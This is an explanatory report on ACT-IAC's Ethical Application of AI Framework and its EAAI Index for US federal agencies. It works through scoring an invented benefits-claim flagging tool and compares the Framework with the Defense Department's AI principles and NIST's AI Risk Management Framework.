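# The ACT-IAC Ethical Application of Artificial Intelligence Framework for US Federal Agencies

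## Who wrote the framework and what standing it has

The Ethical Application of Artificial Intelligence Framework ("the Framework") is a white paper that gives US federal agencies a way to judge the ethics of an AI system. The American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council (ACT-IAC), a non-profit in which government and industry staff work together, published it on 8 October 2020. Assessors rate a system on bias, fairness, transparency, responsibility and interpretability, and the ratings produce a single score, the EAAI Index. Ethical AI and Librarianship (2025), a resource guide hosted by the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, lists the paper as 32 pages long and the index as ranging from 5 to 250.

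According to the abstract of ACT-IAC's *Ethical Application of Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2020), organisations increasingly depend on AI, so they need a way to decide how much to trust it and to monitor it for harm once it is running. Jordan Smith, who reported the release for the trade outlet MeriTalk, described the intended readers as government leaders. The paper has no legal force. It came out eight weeks before a presidential order set principles for agencies' own use of AI, and that timing probably explains part of what happened to it afterwards.

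### ACT-IAC and its volunteers

ACT began in 1979 as the Federation of Government Information Processing Councils, a forum for government employees who worked on information technology. In 1989 it created the Industry Advisory Council to bring in private companies. Government executives make up ACT's board, and the industry members include Microsoft, Deloitte and Booz Allen Hamilton. ACT-IAC runs conferences and forums, and its volunteers write guidance in groups called communities of interest. The AI Working Group of the Emerging Technology Community of Interest produced the Framework.

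The same working group had released ACT-IAC's *AI Playbook for the U.S. Federal Government* (2020) earlier in the year, and the Playbook's front matter describes how ACT-IAC produces its papers. Volunteers from public and private organisations follow a collaborative process that ACT-IAC says it has refined over thirty years. They aim for consensus findings that do not represent any particular person or employer. The front matter gives no voting rule and does not specify whether consensus means that everybody agreed or only that nobody objected strongly enough to hold up publication.

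Still, an agency had good reasons to read such papers in 2020. *What Government Can Learn from a New AI Playbook* (2020), an article in the technology vendor's magazine FedTech, described the government's process for AI projects that February as ad hoc, with guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still to come. ACT-IAC's volunteers also knew how federal agencies work. The Playbook, for example, takes contracting staff through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, which general textbooks on machine learning rarely cover. It points to Part 7 for planning a purchase, Part 6 for competition between bidders and Part 43 for changing a contract later.

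### From primer to playbook to scorecard

The Framework was the third paper in a series. The first, the *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Primer* of 12 March 2019, explained what AI is, its limits and risks, the ethical questions it raises and how an agency might use it. More than a dozen federal agencies worked on the Primer with industry partners.

The Playbook followed on 22 January 2020 and dealt with running an AI project. In its press release, ACT-IAC (2020) put the working group behind it at 133 people from government, industry, academia and associations. They divided a project into five phases:

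1. assessing the problem
2. checking whether the organisation is ready
3. selecting a solution
4. implementing it
5. integrating it with the agency's other systems

A "decision gate" separates each phase from the next. There the team reviews what the phase produced and decides whether to continue, stop because AI does not bring enough value, or go back and do more work.

The Playbook already included questions about ethics. During implementation, a team should ask whether it has tested its data for adverse effects, including the rate of false positives against false negatives, and whether legal or personnel staff have also reviewed the data. It should also ask how much explanation the system's users need, since a hospital needs more than a shop. At the gate that follows, everyone involved should share an understanding of what bias the training data might contain and how the project will deal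 with it.

These questions are sensible, but they come without a scale. A team could answer all of them and still not know whether its answers were good enough or how its system compared with others. The Framework was meant to fill that gap. According to Smith, ACT-IAC presented it as a more consistent way to measure the qualities of an AI system, with an overall score that an agency could check again over time.

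### Who took part

ACT-IAC's release page credits the Framework to the AI Working Group and names no individual author. The Playbook, which the group finished less than nine months earlier, gives a better idea of who the members were because it lists authors and contributors with their employers.

That list has 55 names. Thirty-six were federal staff, including eight from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and five from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Sixteen people worked for firms, including IBM, REI Systems and several small consultancies. The remaining three came from the World Bank, the engineering association IEEE and a county development authority in Virginia. The group was therefore mostly civil servants, with a sizeable minority from business. The mix may have been different for the Framework, because membership of a volunteer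 group changes and a paper on ethics may attract different people from a paper on project management.

The minority matters because some of these firms sell technology to the agencies that the papers advise. A vendor's employees who help write the test for an AI system may, even in good faith, write one that their employer's products can pass. The Playbook shows in a small way how close the roles of author and vendor can be. Mallesh Murugesan, one of its authors, was also chief executive of the firm Abeyon, and MeriTalk quoted Murugesan recommending the Playbook to agencies' chief information officers as a roadmap for projects small and large.

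ACT-IAC defends its independence in the Playbook by saying that its findings rest on consensus, that it accepts no government funding, and that the document endorses no technology, product or vendor. Refusing government money protects the group from pressure by agencies, not by vendors. The rule on endorsements prevents open favouritism, though a criterion can still suit one class of product without naming any. Consensus is the strongest protection against vendor pressure, because one company cannot easily push through a clause that its competitors and three dozen civil servants dislike. It is much weaker where all the companies want the same thing, such as a test that relies on the vendor's own account of its system.

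None of this shows that vendors skewed the Framework in their favor. Federal employees outnumber company employees by more than two to one on the Playbook's list, and ACT-IAC published the affiliations. But an agency that asks a vendor to score its own product should consider who wrote the Framework.

### What binds an agency

The Framework is not binding. ACT-IAC is not part of the government and has no power to issue rules, so agencies may adopt the Framework, borrow from it or ignore it. Federal staff participated, but this does not commit their employers. According to its disclaimer, the Playbook does not necessarily represent the official views of the people and organisations involved, and ACT-IAC accepts no responsibility for the consequences of using the information.

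The binding rules came from the White House, starting almost at once with OMB memorandum M-21-06 on 17 November 2020. The memorandum tells agencies how to approach regulating AI in the private sector, so it has little bearing on a benefits office that wants to use a model to screen its own claims.

Executive Order 13960, of 3 December 2020, does apply to that office. It sets nine principles for agencies that design, develop, acquire or use AI. HHS (2023), the Department of Health and Human Services, reproduces them in an appendix to its own playbook on trustworthy AI. Under the order, agencies' use of AI must be:

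- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

The order uses "shall" throughout and contains no score. Under the seventh principle, agencies must regularly test their applications against the principles, and should keep a mechanism for switching off a system whose performance departs from its intended use. Under the ninth, they must train the staff responsible for AI, and monitor and document their own compliance.

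The order requires each agency to inventory its AI uses every year and share the inventory with other agencies and, as far as practicable, with the public. Parker (2023), in *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, told a Senate committee that twenty departments and agencies had catalogued their uses by 10 May 2023. Parker, a computer scientist who had been the founding director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, also criticised the lack of overarching guidance on agencies' use of AI, which in Parker's view was slowing responsible adoption. The order and a 2020 statute had both directed OMB to write such guidance, but two and a half years later OMB had not done so. It had announced only that month that it would publish a draft over the summer.

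For more than three years after the Framework appeared, civilian agencies had principles they were required to follow but no detailed instructions for doing so. A ready-made scorecard could have been most useful during that period.

OMB closed the gap in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, which it replaced in April 2025 with M-25-21. M-25-21 focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and monitor performance and adverse effects once the systems are in use. They must also train operators, ensure adequate human oversight, give people harmed by a decision a route to a remedy or appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document compliance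 with these minimum practices and required them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless they had granted a waiver.

A good EAAI Index score does not by itself satisfy any of these requirements. The work behind the score might well help with the impact assessment, because an assessor who has looked for bias in a system can include the findings as evidence. M-24-10 lasted only about a year, so anyone relying on M-25-21 should first check whether OMB has amended or replaced it.

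### Whether agencies used it

ACT-IAC's release page quotes Gil Alterovitz, who led the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, praising the Framework as "a valuable tool to help guide government and industry". Alterovitz was a senior federal official but hardly a detached one, since he co-wrote the Playbook.

Eight months later Alterovitz co-wrote *Ethical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Makridis, Hurley and colleagues, 2021), a commentary on how the VA should use AI ethically in research on veterans' health. The commentary applies three of the nine principles in Executive Order 13960 to the VA: weighing benefits against risks, making sure that a model is accurate for veterans who are missing from the VA's records, and making its results understandable to clinicians and patients. It also draws on the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of ethics for research on human subjects,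 and on the VA's existing principles for veterans' data. It does not cite the Framework, though the two cover almost the same subject. The omission is telling because Alterovitz had publicly supported the Framework, although a short commentary in a medical journal cannot cite everything.

Other agencies wrote their own guidance. ATARC's *From Ethics to Operations* (2022), a survey by a working group of the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center, counted dozens of separate federal groups working on AI ethics, policy and technology, and warned that their policies might be inconsistent or incompatible. By then the Defense Department, the intelligence community and NASA each had an ethics framework, and the Department of Energy planned to draft principles. An outside paper like ACT-IAC's had to compete with these, and agency staff had an obvious reason to prefer their own department's guidance.

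HHS did the same. Its *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* aims to explain the principles of Executive Order 13960 to the department's leaders, and describes itself as neither a formal policy nor a standard. For a system already in operation, HHS recommends a review at least once a year, in which staff answer questions under six headings, from fairness to reliability, and then approve the system, approve it with conditions or decline it. The EAAI Index instead gives managers a score and leaves that decision to them.

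NITAAC, the office at the National Institutes of Health that runs technology contracts for the whole government, published *A Guide to Federal Playbooks on Artificial Intelligence* for federal buyers in 2024. The guide links to material from 19 federal bodies, including the Department of Energy's risk management playbook, an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office and OMB's guidance on buying AI. None of ACT-IAC's three papers appears, but the guide lists only the government's own material and would have left out the Framework however popular it was. Parker's testimony, which does not mention ACT-IAC, is perhaps better evidence of the Framework's standing. Parker wanted every agency to begin with a standard assessment of the risks of each AI use, which is close to what ACT-IAC had offered, but asked Congress to require the National Institute of Standards and Technology's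 framework instead.

None of this includes a documented case of an agency scoring a system with the EAAI Index. An agency may still have done so, since a project team could have filled in the scorecard, found it helpful and never published it.

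## How to assess a system with the five components and the index

The published descriptions of the Framework explain its five components reasonably well but barely explain how to calculate the index. ACT-IAC's abstract, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee guide and Smith's article give no formula or weights and do not specify whether a high score is good. Scoring a real system therefore requires the scorecard at the end of the white paper.

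### Define the system and its mission

ACT-IAC's abstract links the index to "desired mission outcomes", so the assessor should begin by writing down what the system is for, whom it affects and what happens after it produces a result. In an invented example, a tool flags benefit claims that may contain errors, and the agency holds payment on each flagged claim until a caseworker has checked it. The assessor should treat the caseworker and the hold as parts of the system, along with the model, because the same model would do much less harm if the agency kept paying people during the check.

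This is also the time to ask whether the agency should use such a tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises state leaders for working out how to implement AI systems before deciding whether the systems are appropriate. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) traces some biases to the same early stage, when people frame the problem and choose the data. If the agency frames its mission as recovering overpayments, for instance, its developers will build a tool that finds people who received too much. The tool will miss people who received too little, and a scorecard based on the same mission will not reveal them.

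### Rate the five components

According to Smith, assessors score each component on indicators, which measure the quality of a characteristic, and implications, which measure impact. An indicator is something the assessor can observe about the system, such as the share of correct claims that the tool flags. An implication is the effect that follows, such as a claimant missing rent while their payment is on hold.

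It makes sense to rate the two separately, because the same error rate can be trivial in one system and serious in another. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave a medical example when it advised NIST on managing AI risks. A system that looks for cancer in scans can send a healthy patient for needless procedures or miss a tumour and delay treatment, and a simple accuracy figure counts each of these as one mistake.

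The definitions in this table follow the Wisconsin guide's summary of ACT-IAC's paper. The indicators and implications are invented to show what an assessor of the benefits tool might look for.

| Component | Definition | Possible indicator | Possible implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Influences on the decisions of the people and organisations involved, such as the diversity of their teams across nine federally protected classes | Who chose the training data, and who reviewed the choice | The team overlooks a common reason why correct claims look odd |
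| Fairness | Inclusive and impartial treatment of individuals and groups, so that outcomes are equitable | Share of correct claims flagged in each group | One group waits for its money more often |
| Transparency | The system's ability to explain clearly how and why it produces its results | Whether each flag comes with reasons | Caseworkers do not know what to check |
| Responsibility | Accountability of people and organisations for how they use AI and for the consequences | Whether a named official can switch the tool off | A known fault continues for months |
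| Interpretability | Outputs that are consistent, meaningful and understandable to a wide range of people | Whether claimants understand the letter about the flag | Claimants send the wrong documents and wait longer |

ACT-IAC uses the word "bias" in an unusual way. People who call an AI system biased generally mean that its data or results are skewed, but ACT-IAC puts skewed results under fairness. Schwartz and colleagues divide AI bias into three categories: systemic bias, where an institution's ordinary practices favour some groups; statistical bias, where a sample does not represent the population; and human bias, meaning systematic errors in people's thinking. ACT-IAC's definition covers human bias and probably some systemic bias.

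Separate ratings let a manager see when a diverse and careful team has built a tool that treats people unequally. The assessor can also rate bias before the tool has produced any outcomes.

Skewed data, however, has no obvious place in the scheme. Suppose the developers trained the benefits tool mostly on claims from cities. Reviewing the make-up of the team would not reveal this, and a fairness test would show it only if somebody thought to compare city claimants with rural ones, who are not a federally protected class. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, listed unrepresentative data as a source of discrimination, alongside opaque models and designers' mistaken assumptions. If bad data makes the tool equally unreliable for every group, a test that only compares groups will not detect the problem.

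Team diversity is another indicator that needs care. The Bipartisan Policy Center considers a diverse workforce necessary for identifying AI risks, and people with different backgrounds plausibly notice different problems. But a headcount is only indirect evidence of how a team made its decisions. The minutes of the meeting where the team chose its data would probably be more informative. Schwartz and colleagues warn against the "McNamara fallacy", the belief that quantitative measures are better and more objective than other observations. An assessor could easily make this mistake with diversity, because staff are easy to count.

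Transparency and interpretability overlap, so if the tool gives no reasons for its flags, it will presumably lose points on both. If all five components count equally, explanation makes up two-fifths of the index and fairness one-fifth. An assessor can reduce this double counting by asking under transparency whether the system gives its reasons, and under interpretability whether the people who receive those reasons can understand them. A claimant, for example, might be unable to use a list of forty weighted variables that might satisfy an engineer.

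Privacy is not one of the five components, and none of the published descriptions places it under any of them. Responsibility might cover a data leak, since a leak is a consequence of using the system, but this is a guess. A benefits tool could therefore do well on all five components while collecting far more medical and household data than it needs. Other evaluation guides address privacy explicitly. *AI Ready* (CPSAI, 2024), written for health and human services agencies, has a section on privacy and security. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) makes privacy compliance one of five dimensions for evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An agency that uses the EAAI Index should assess privacy separately and report the result next to the score.

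### Rating fairness in the benefits example

Suppose the agency tries the tool on two groups of 1,000 claimants and then has staff check every claim by hand. All the figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with real errors | 60 | 60 |
| Claims flagged | 100 | 180 |
| Real errors caught | 54 | 54 |
| Correct claims flagged | 46 | 126 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
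| False-positive rate | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Share of flags that find an error | 54% | 30% |

Two assessors can both calculate correctly and still rate the tool's fairness differently if they choose different measures. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the tool catches, which is 54 out of 60 in both groups. An assessor who chose this measure would rate the tool's fairness high. The false-positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the tool wrongly flags, which is 46 out of 940 in group A and 126 out of 940 in group B. An assessor who chose this measure would rate its fairness low, because an honest claimant in group B is nearly three times as likely as one in group A to have a payment held.

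A legal rule of thumb does not settle the matter, because the result depends on which rates are compared. Under federal hiring guidelines, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, enforcement agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The tool passes if the rule is applied to the claimants it does not flag, who are 90% of group A and 82% of group B, a ratio of 91%. It fails if the rule is applied to the flagged claimants, since group A's rate of 10% is only 56% of group B's 18%. The first reading is closer to the original rule, which concerns people selected for something they want, but the rule was not written for benefit claims.

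Courts have not agreed on one test of discrimination either. Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is practically as well as statistically significant. The disparity in the example is both. The gap between the false-positive rates is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and it leaves an additional 80 honest people in group B waiting for money.

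The false-positive rate should count most in this tool's rating, because a wrong flag harms claimants. Detection matters too, but mainly for the agency's budget. Whichever measure the assessors prefer, they should choose it and record their reasons before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that wants a good score can calculate several measures and report the most favorable one.

The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that many fairness measures can be mutually exclusive, so people looking at the same data can reach very different conclusions. The conflict in the table above is avoidable because both groups have the same number of real errors. If the developers cut group B's false flags from 126 to 46, every measure would match across the two groups.

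Now suppose that 120 people in group B have real errors, and that the tool catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct claims in both groups. It flags 101 people in group A, of whom 54 (53%) have errors, and 152 people in group B, of whom 108 (71%) have errors. A flagged person in group A is much more likely to have made a correct claim, even though the tool's error rates are the same for both groups. The agency cannot remove that difference without making the error rates unequal, unless the tool stops flagging correct claims. It has to decide which inequality it can defend, and the scorecard should record that decision along with the number.

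Group averages can also conceal harm to individuals. Schwartz and colleagues describe "screen out", in which someone does badly on an employer's test because of a disability and loses a job opportunity. They point out that equal results between groups do not necessarily prevent it. Something similar could happen with benefits if the tool treated late paperwork as suspicious and a claimant filed late because of a hospital stay. The assessor would have to read some individual cases to find such harm.

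All of these harms can occur without bad intentions. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a civil rights briefing, observes that most AI systems are not designed to discriminate, and that secrecy and complexity can make unequal treatment very hard to discover. An agency that buys its benefits tool should therefore make sure it can get the flags and outcomes for each group, because the assessor cannot fill in the table without them.

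The assessor should also check whether the agency has enough caseworkers. Of the tool's 280 flags, 172 fall on correct claims. If the agency relies on human review to correct these errors, it needs enough reviewers, and it may not have them. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported this view from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. With too few caseworkers, the holds last longer, and group B suffers most. The tool's error rates stay the same, but the implication gets worse, so the assessor should give a worse rating.

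### Total the scorecard

The index ranges from 5 to 250. The simplest explanation is that the assessor rates each of the five components from 1 to 50 and adds the ratings with equal weight, but this is an inference. The range would be the same if the assessor rated each component's indicators from 1 to 10 and its implications from 1 to 5, multiplied the two, and added the results. Unequal weights that averaged one would also give this range.

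It is just as unclear whether a high score is good or bad. The Wisconsin guide describes the score as a way to quantify a system's "ethical strengths and risks", which fits either reading. Many risk assessments multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity, so a higher number means more risk. An agency that assumed 200 was a pass could approve its worst system.

Suppose, for illustration, that the five components get equally weighted ratings from 1 to 50, where higher is better. If the benefits tool gets 10 for fairness and 40 for each of the others, its total is 170. A second tool that gets 34 on every component also totals 170. A manager who sees only the totals will think the tools are equally good, though the first has a serious fairness problem and the second is mediocre throughout. Adding the ratings lets good documentation offset wrongly held payments, even though the documentation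 doesn't help the group B claimants whose payments are held.

A system can have a high total and still rate very low on one component. On the same assumptions, a system with four perfect ratings would score 201 if its fifth rating were 1, or 200 if the scale allowed a zero. Only a total of 225 or more guarantees that every component reaches at least 25, the halfway mark.

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum score for each component. With a minimum of 25, the first tool fails on fairness and the second passes. The Hong Kong government's *Ethical AI Framework* uses a related idea without numerical minimums. Projects must achieve two of its twelve principles, "transparency and interpretability" and "reliability, robustness and security", as a foundation for the others. The reasoning is that nobody can verify whether an unreliable system has followed the remaining principles. Likewise, under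 OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a system's other merits cannot make up for risks that an agency cannot properly mitigate.

Any minimum score is somewhat arbitrary, and a team whose tool gets 24, one point short, will be tempted to find another point. The agency should at least set the minimum before the assessment and require evidence for a rating near it.

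Another remedy is to vary the weights and see how the scores change. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a comparable summary score, the AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI producers on how far they let affected people take part in decisions. The index gives equal weight to four pillars, so a strong pillar can also offset a weak one, but its method includes a sensitivity analysis, which checks how much the result depends on such choices. If fairness gets a weight of 2 and the other components 0.75 each, the first of the two tools above drops to 140 and the second stays at 170. The ranking should not decide a purchase if it changes this easily.

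### Choose the raters and repeat the assessment

Ratings depend on who gives them. If one assessor rates the benefits tool's fairness at 45 because its detection rates are equal across groups, and another rates it at 15 because its false-positive rates differ, their totals will be 30 points apart even if they agree on everything else. Averaging the two ratings to 30 would hide a disagreement about how to judge fairness, which the agency needs to discuss. It is better for at least two people to rate the system separately, compare their reasons and publish the range if they still disagree.

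More raters will not help much if they all share the same blind spot. The team that built a system knows it best and has useful evidence, but it also has a stake in the result. Schwartz and colleagues list groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in, among the biases that affect groups working on AI. They add that teams often misjudge what human oversight can accomplish. In the benefits example, the developers might sincerely believe that caseworkers will catch every wrong flag.

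Self-assessment is still common, partly because it is cheap. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act relies mainly on manufacturers to assess their own products, and presents this as a weakness. For the EAAI Index, a sensible compromise is for the system's builders to supply the evidence and someone outside the team to assign the ratings. The AI Pluralism Index goes further and credits only practices that can be audited from public evidence. Agencies could not publish everything about a fraud-detection tool, but they could apply the same rule internally by giving no points for undocumented claims.

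A single index score is probably most useful for tracking one system over time, as ACT-IAC intended. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that systems that keep updating from users' behaviour can be fair one day and discriminatory another. It also suggested tracking agencies' AI programs with something like the yearly grades Congress gives agencies for managing information technology. Comparing a system's score with its earlier ones avoids some of the problems of comparing, for example, a benefits tool with a chatbot, because their ratings are based on quite different evidence.

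The agency must keep the method constant from year to year. New assessors should first rate last year's evidence, so that a change of raters does not look like a change in the system. Assessors should always report the five ratings with the total. If a tool was rated 34 on every component last year and is now rated 40 on four components and 10 on fairness, its total is still 170, but it has become much worse for some claimants.

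The score can also start a discussion. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI* describes a workshop run by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, where groups scored the severity and likelihood of ethical risks in several scenarios and then proposed ways to reduce them. Even an imprecise score is useful in such a setting, because a lawyer who writes down 15 and an engineer who writes down 45 have to explain their scores to each other.

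There is less evidence that ethics scores predict harm. Pallikala and Hariprasad's recent work specifies a protocol and test scenarios for their five dimensions, but leaves applying them to a range of real agents for future research. An agency could run a modest test of the EAAI Index by scoring several systems, waiting a year and checking whether those with poor scores had drawn more complaints and successful appeals.

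## How the framework compares with the Defense Department's principles and NIST's framework

An agency that finds the EAAI Index too uncertain can consult two government documents on the same subject, though neither produces a score. The Defense Department adopted five AI ethical principles (the "DoD principles") in February 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines, released its AI Risk Management Framework ("AI RMF") in January 2023. Both address security and the ability to switch a system off, which ACT-IAC's five components do not mention.

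### The Defense Department's five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, spent 15 months developing the principles and consulted AI experts, current and former officials, and the public. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives the text, which comes down to these commitments:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
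- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how it was developed, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department designs systems so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

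The Defense Department's principles apply to its own staff in both combat and non-combat work. They would cover a tool that checks military families' health claims as well as one that identifies targets in drone footage. Civilian agencies may adopt them but do not have to.

The Defense Department's principles use "will" throughout, and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promises on its web page *Responsible AI*, still online in September 2026, not to develop or deploy AI that conflicts with them. This language suggests a stronger legal basis than the principles have, since *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, traces them to a memorandum from the defense secretary. In 2021 the deputy secretary issued a second memorandum, which set six tenets for putting the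 principles into practice. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and left the military services and defense agencies to find the staff and money for their share.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, as saying that the 2021 memorandum is "not a department instruction". GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the lack of staff is harder to excuse. By February 2026, the division that manages training on the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions,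 and GAO considered it unlikely to fill the rest.

In November 2023 the department released a toolkit, announced in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), that project teams can use voluntarily to assess their own work. A team goes through six activities in order, starting with setting foundations, and can choose from more than 70 software tools for reducing risks, most of them open-source. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, users can trace each element of the toolkit back to one of the principles. A companion guide covers risk. CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* notes that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, so the designers wanted something lightweight. An agency considering the scorecard in ACT-IAC's 32-page paper might have the same concern.

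### What changed at the Pentagon in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that redefines "Responsible AI" (Department of War, 2026). The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, must avoid models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and use models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

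The strategy does not repeal or mention the DoD principles. But Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles come from a memorandum, so the board could presumably waive requirements that rest on them alone. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and, according to GAO, has also supervised CDAO, the office in charge of responsible AI, since August 2025.

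Four of the Defense Department's five principles seem fairly safe. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for AI systems in national security to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These requirements are close to the responsible, reliable and governable principles, and accountability would be hard to preserve without some traceability.

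The equitable principle has a less certain future. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that an October memo to the department's buyers supported President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A department can pursue political neutrality in a chatbot's answers while neglecting whether a system makes more mistakes about one group of people. By May 2025, CDAO had already renamed the toolkit the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, though the toolkit still refers to the ethical principles.

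### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to develop the AI RMF, and NIST did so with a public call for information, three workshops and two drafts open to comment. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its core consists of four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate. This continues through all the other work.
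- **Map:** staff describe the system's purpose and setting, and work out whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** they test the system and track the risks they have identified, with numbers where numbers are suitable.
- **Manage:** they decide whether to go ahead, which risks to deal with first, and what to do when something goes wrong.

The AI RMF also describes the qualities of a trustworthy system. It should work accurately and consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and failures, protect privacy, and be fair, with harmful biases kept under control. The organisation should be open about the system and answer for it, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its results mean. NIST treats accuracy and consistency, which it calls validity and reliability, as the base for the other qualities, so other strengths cannot make up for a lack of them.

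NIST does not score any of this or set a pass mark. A companion playbook suggests actions for each outcome, and organisations choose the ones that suit them. In July 2024, NIST released a supplement on particular risks of generative AI. The project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists an April 2026 concept note for a similar supplement on critical infrastructure.

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current, but NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, and it does not appear to have released a new version since. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias, so NIST could keep the framework's last characteristic as it is, cut it back or rename it. An agency that relies on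 the AI RMF should record which version it used. On NIST's website, the topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, uses the administration's new term for AI but lists the AI RMF under its old name.

### ACT-IAC's filing with NIST

NIST began the work with a request for information on 29 July 2021, more than nine months after ACT-IAC published the Framework. In the notice (Federal Register, 2021), NIST asked for existing frameworks, methods and tools that it should consider. The Framework fit the request, but ACT-IAC's known filing is the *AI Playbook* of January 2020, which predates the Framework. It is unclear whether ACT-IAC also sent the Framework, either as an attachment or separately.

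There is no evidence that the Framework influenced the AI RMF. Both discuss fairness, transparency, interpretability and bias, but these terms were already common in AI ethics, and NIST had listed all of them in its request before it received any responses. Someone at NIST may have read ACT-IAC's paper in 2020, but the shared terms don't show that.

The link between the two government documents is better documented. CDAO's slides on the toolkit list the AI RMF and its playbook among the toolkit's sources, so a Defense Department team that uses the toolkit is already using some of NIST's approach.

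### The three documents side by side

| | The Framework | DoD principles | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Government and industry volunteers at ACT-IAC | Defense Department, on an advisory board's recommendation | NIST, at Congress's direction |
| Force | None | Department policy, set by memorandum | Voluntary |
| Scope | Mainly federal agencies | The department's AI, in combat and elsewhere | Any organisation |
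| Unit assessed | One AI system | AI systems and the conduct of staff | An organisation and its AI systems |
| Output | A score from 5 to 250 | None required; the toolkit helps teams track risks | A record of risks and decisions, with no total |
| Privacy | No component | No principle | A characteristic of its own |
| Security | No component | Under "reliable" | Under "secure and resilient" |
| Reliability | Consistent outputs, under interpretability | A principle of its own | The base for the other characteristics |
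| Switching a system off | Not named; could fit under responsibility | Under "governable" | Under the manage function |

The column for the Framework is based on published summaries, which may leave out indicators for privacy or security in ACT-IAC's scorecard. Even if the scorecard has them, an agency could not tell from the five ratings how the system did on either.

The Defense Department's principles do not include one on privacy, but privacy law still applies to the department, as it does to a civilian agency that uses the Framework. In both cases, the assessor has to remember to consider privacy.

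### What each would do about the benefits tool

In the invented benefits example, the tool wrongly flags 4.9% of people with correct claims in group A and 13.4% in group B, and the agency holds their payments. An assessor using the Framework would record the two rates as an indicator and the delayed payments as an implication, then give fairness a low rating. According to UWM's *Ethical AI and Librarianship* (2025), ACT-IAC also provides strategies for monitoring each component, so the assessor would presumably check the rates again later. The manager who receives the score decides what to do about the rates in the meantime.

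Suppose the Defense Department used the same tool on military families' claims. Under the equitable principle, the assessor would find out why the tool flags group B so often and what the developers had done about it. The traceable principle should help, because staff ought to be able to audit the training data. But the department promises only to take deliberate steps, so a team that retrained the model twice and brought group B's rate down to 11% could argue that it had complied. The governable principle offers a stronger remedy, because an official could switch the tool off for holding up honest people's payments, which nobody intended.

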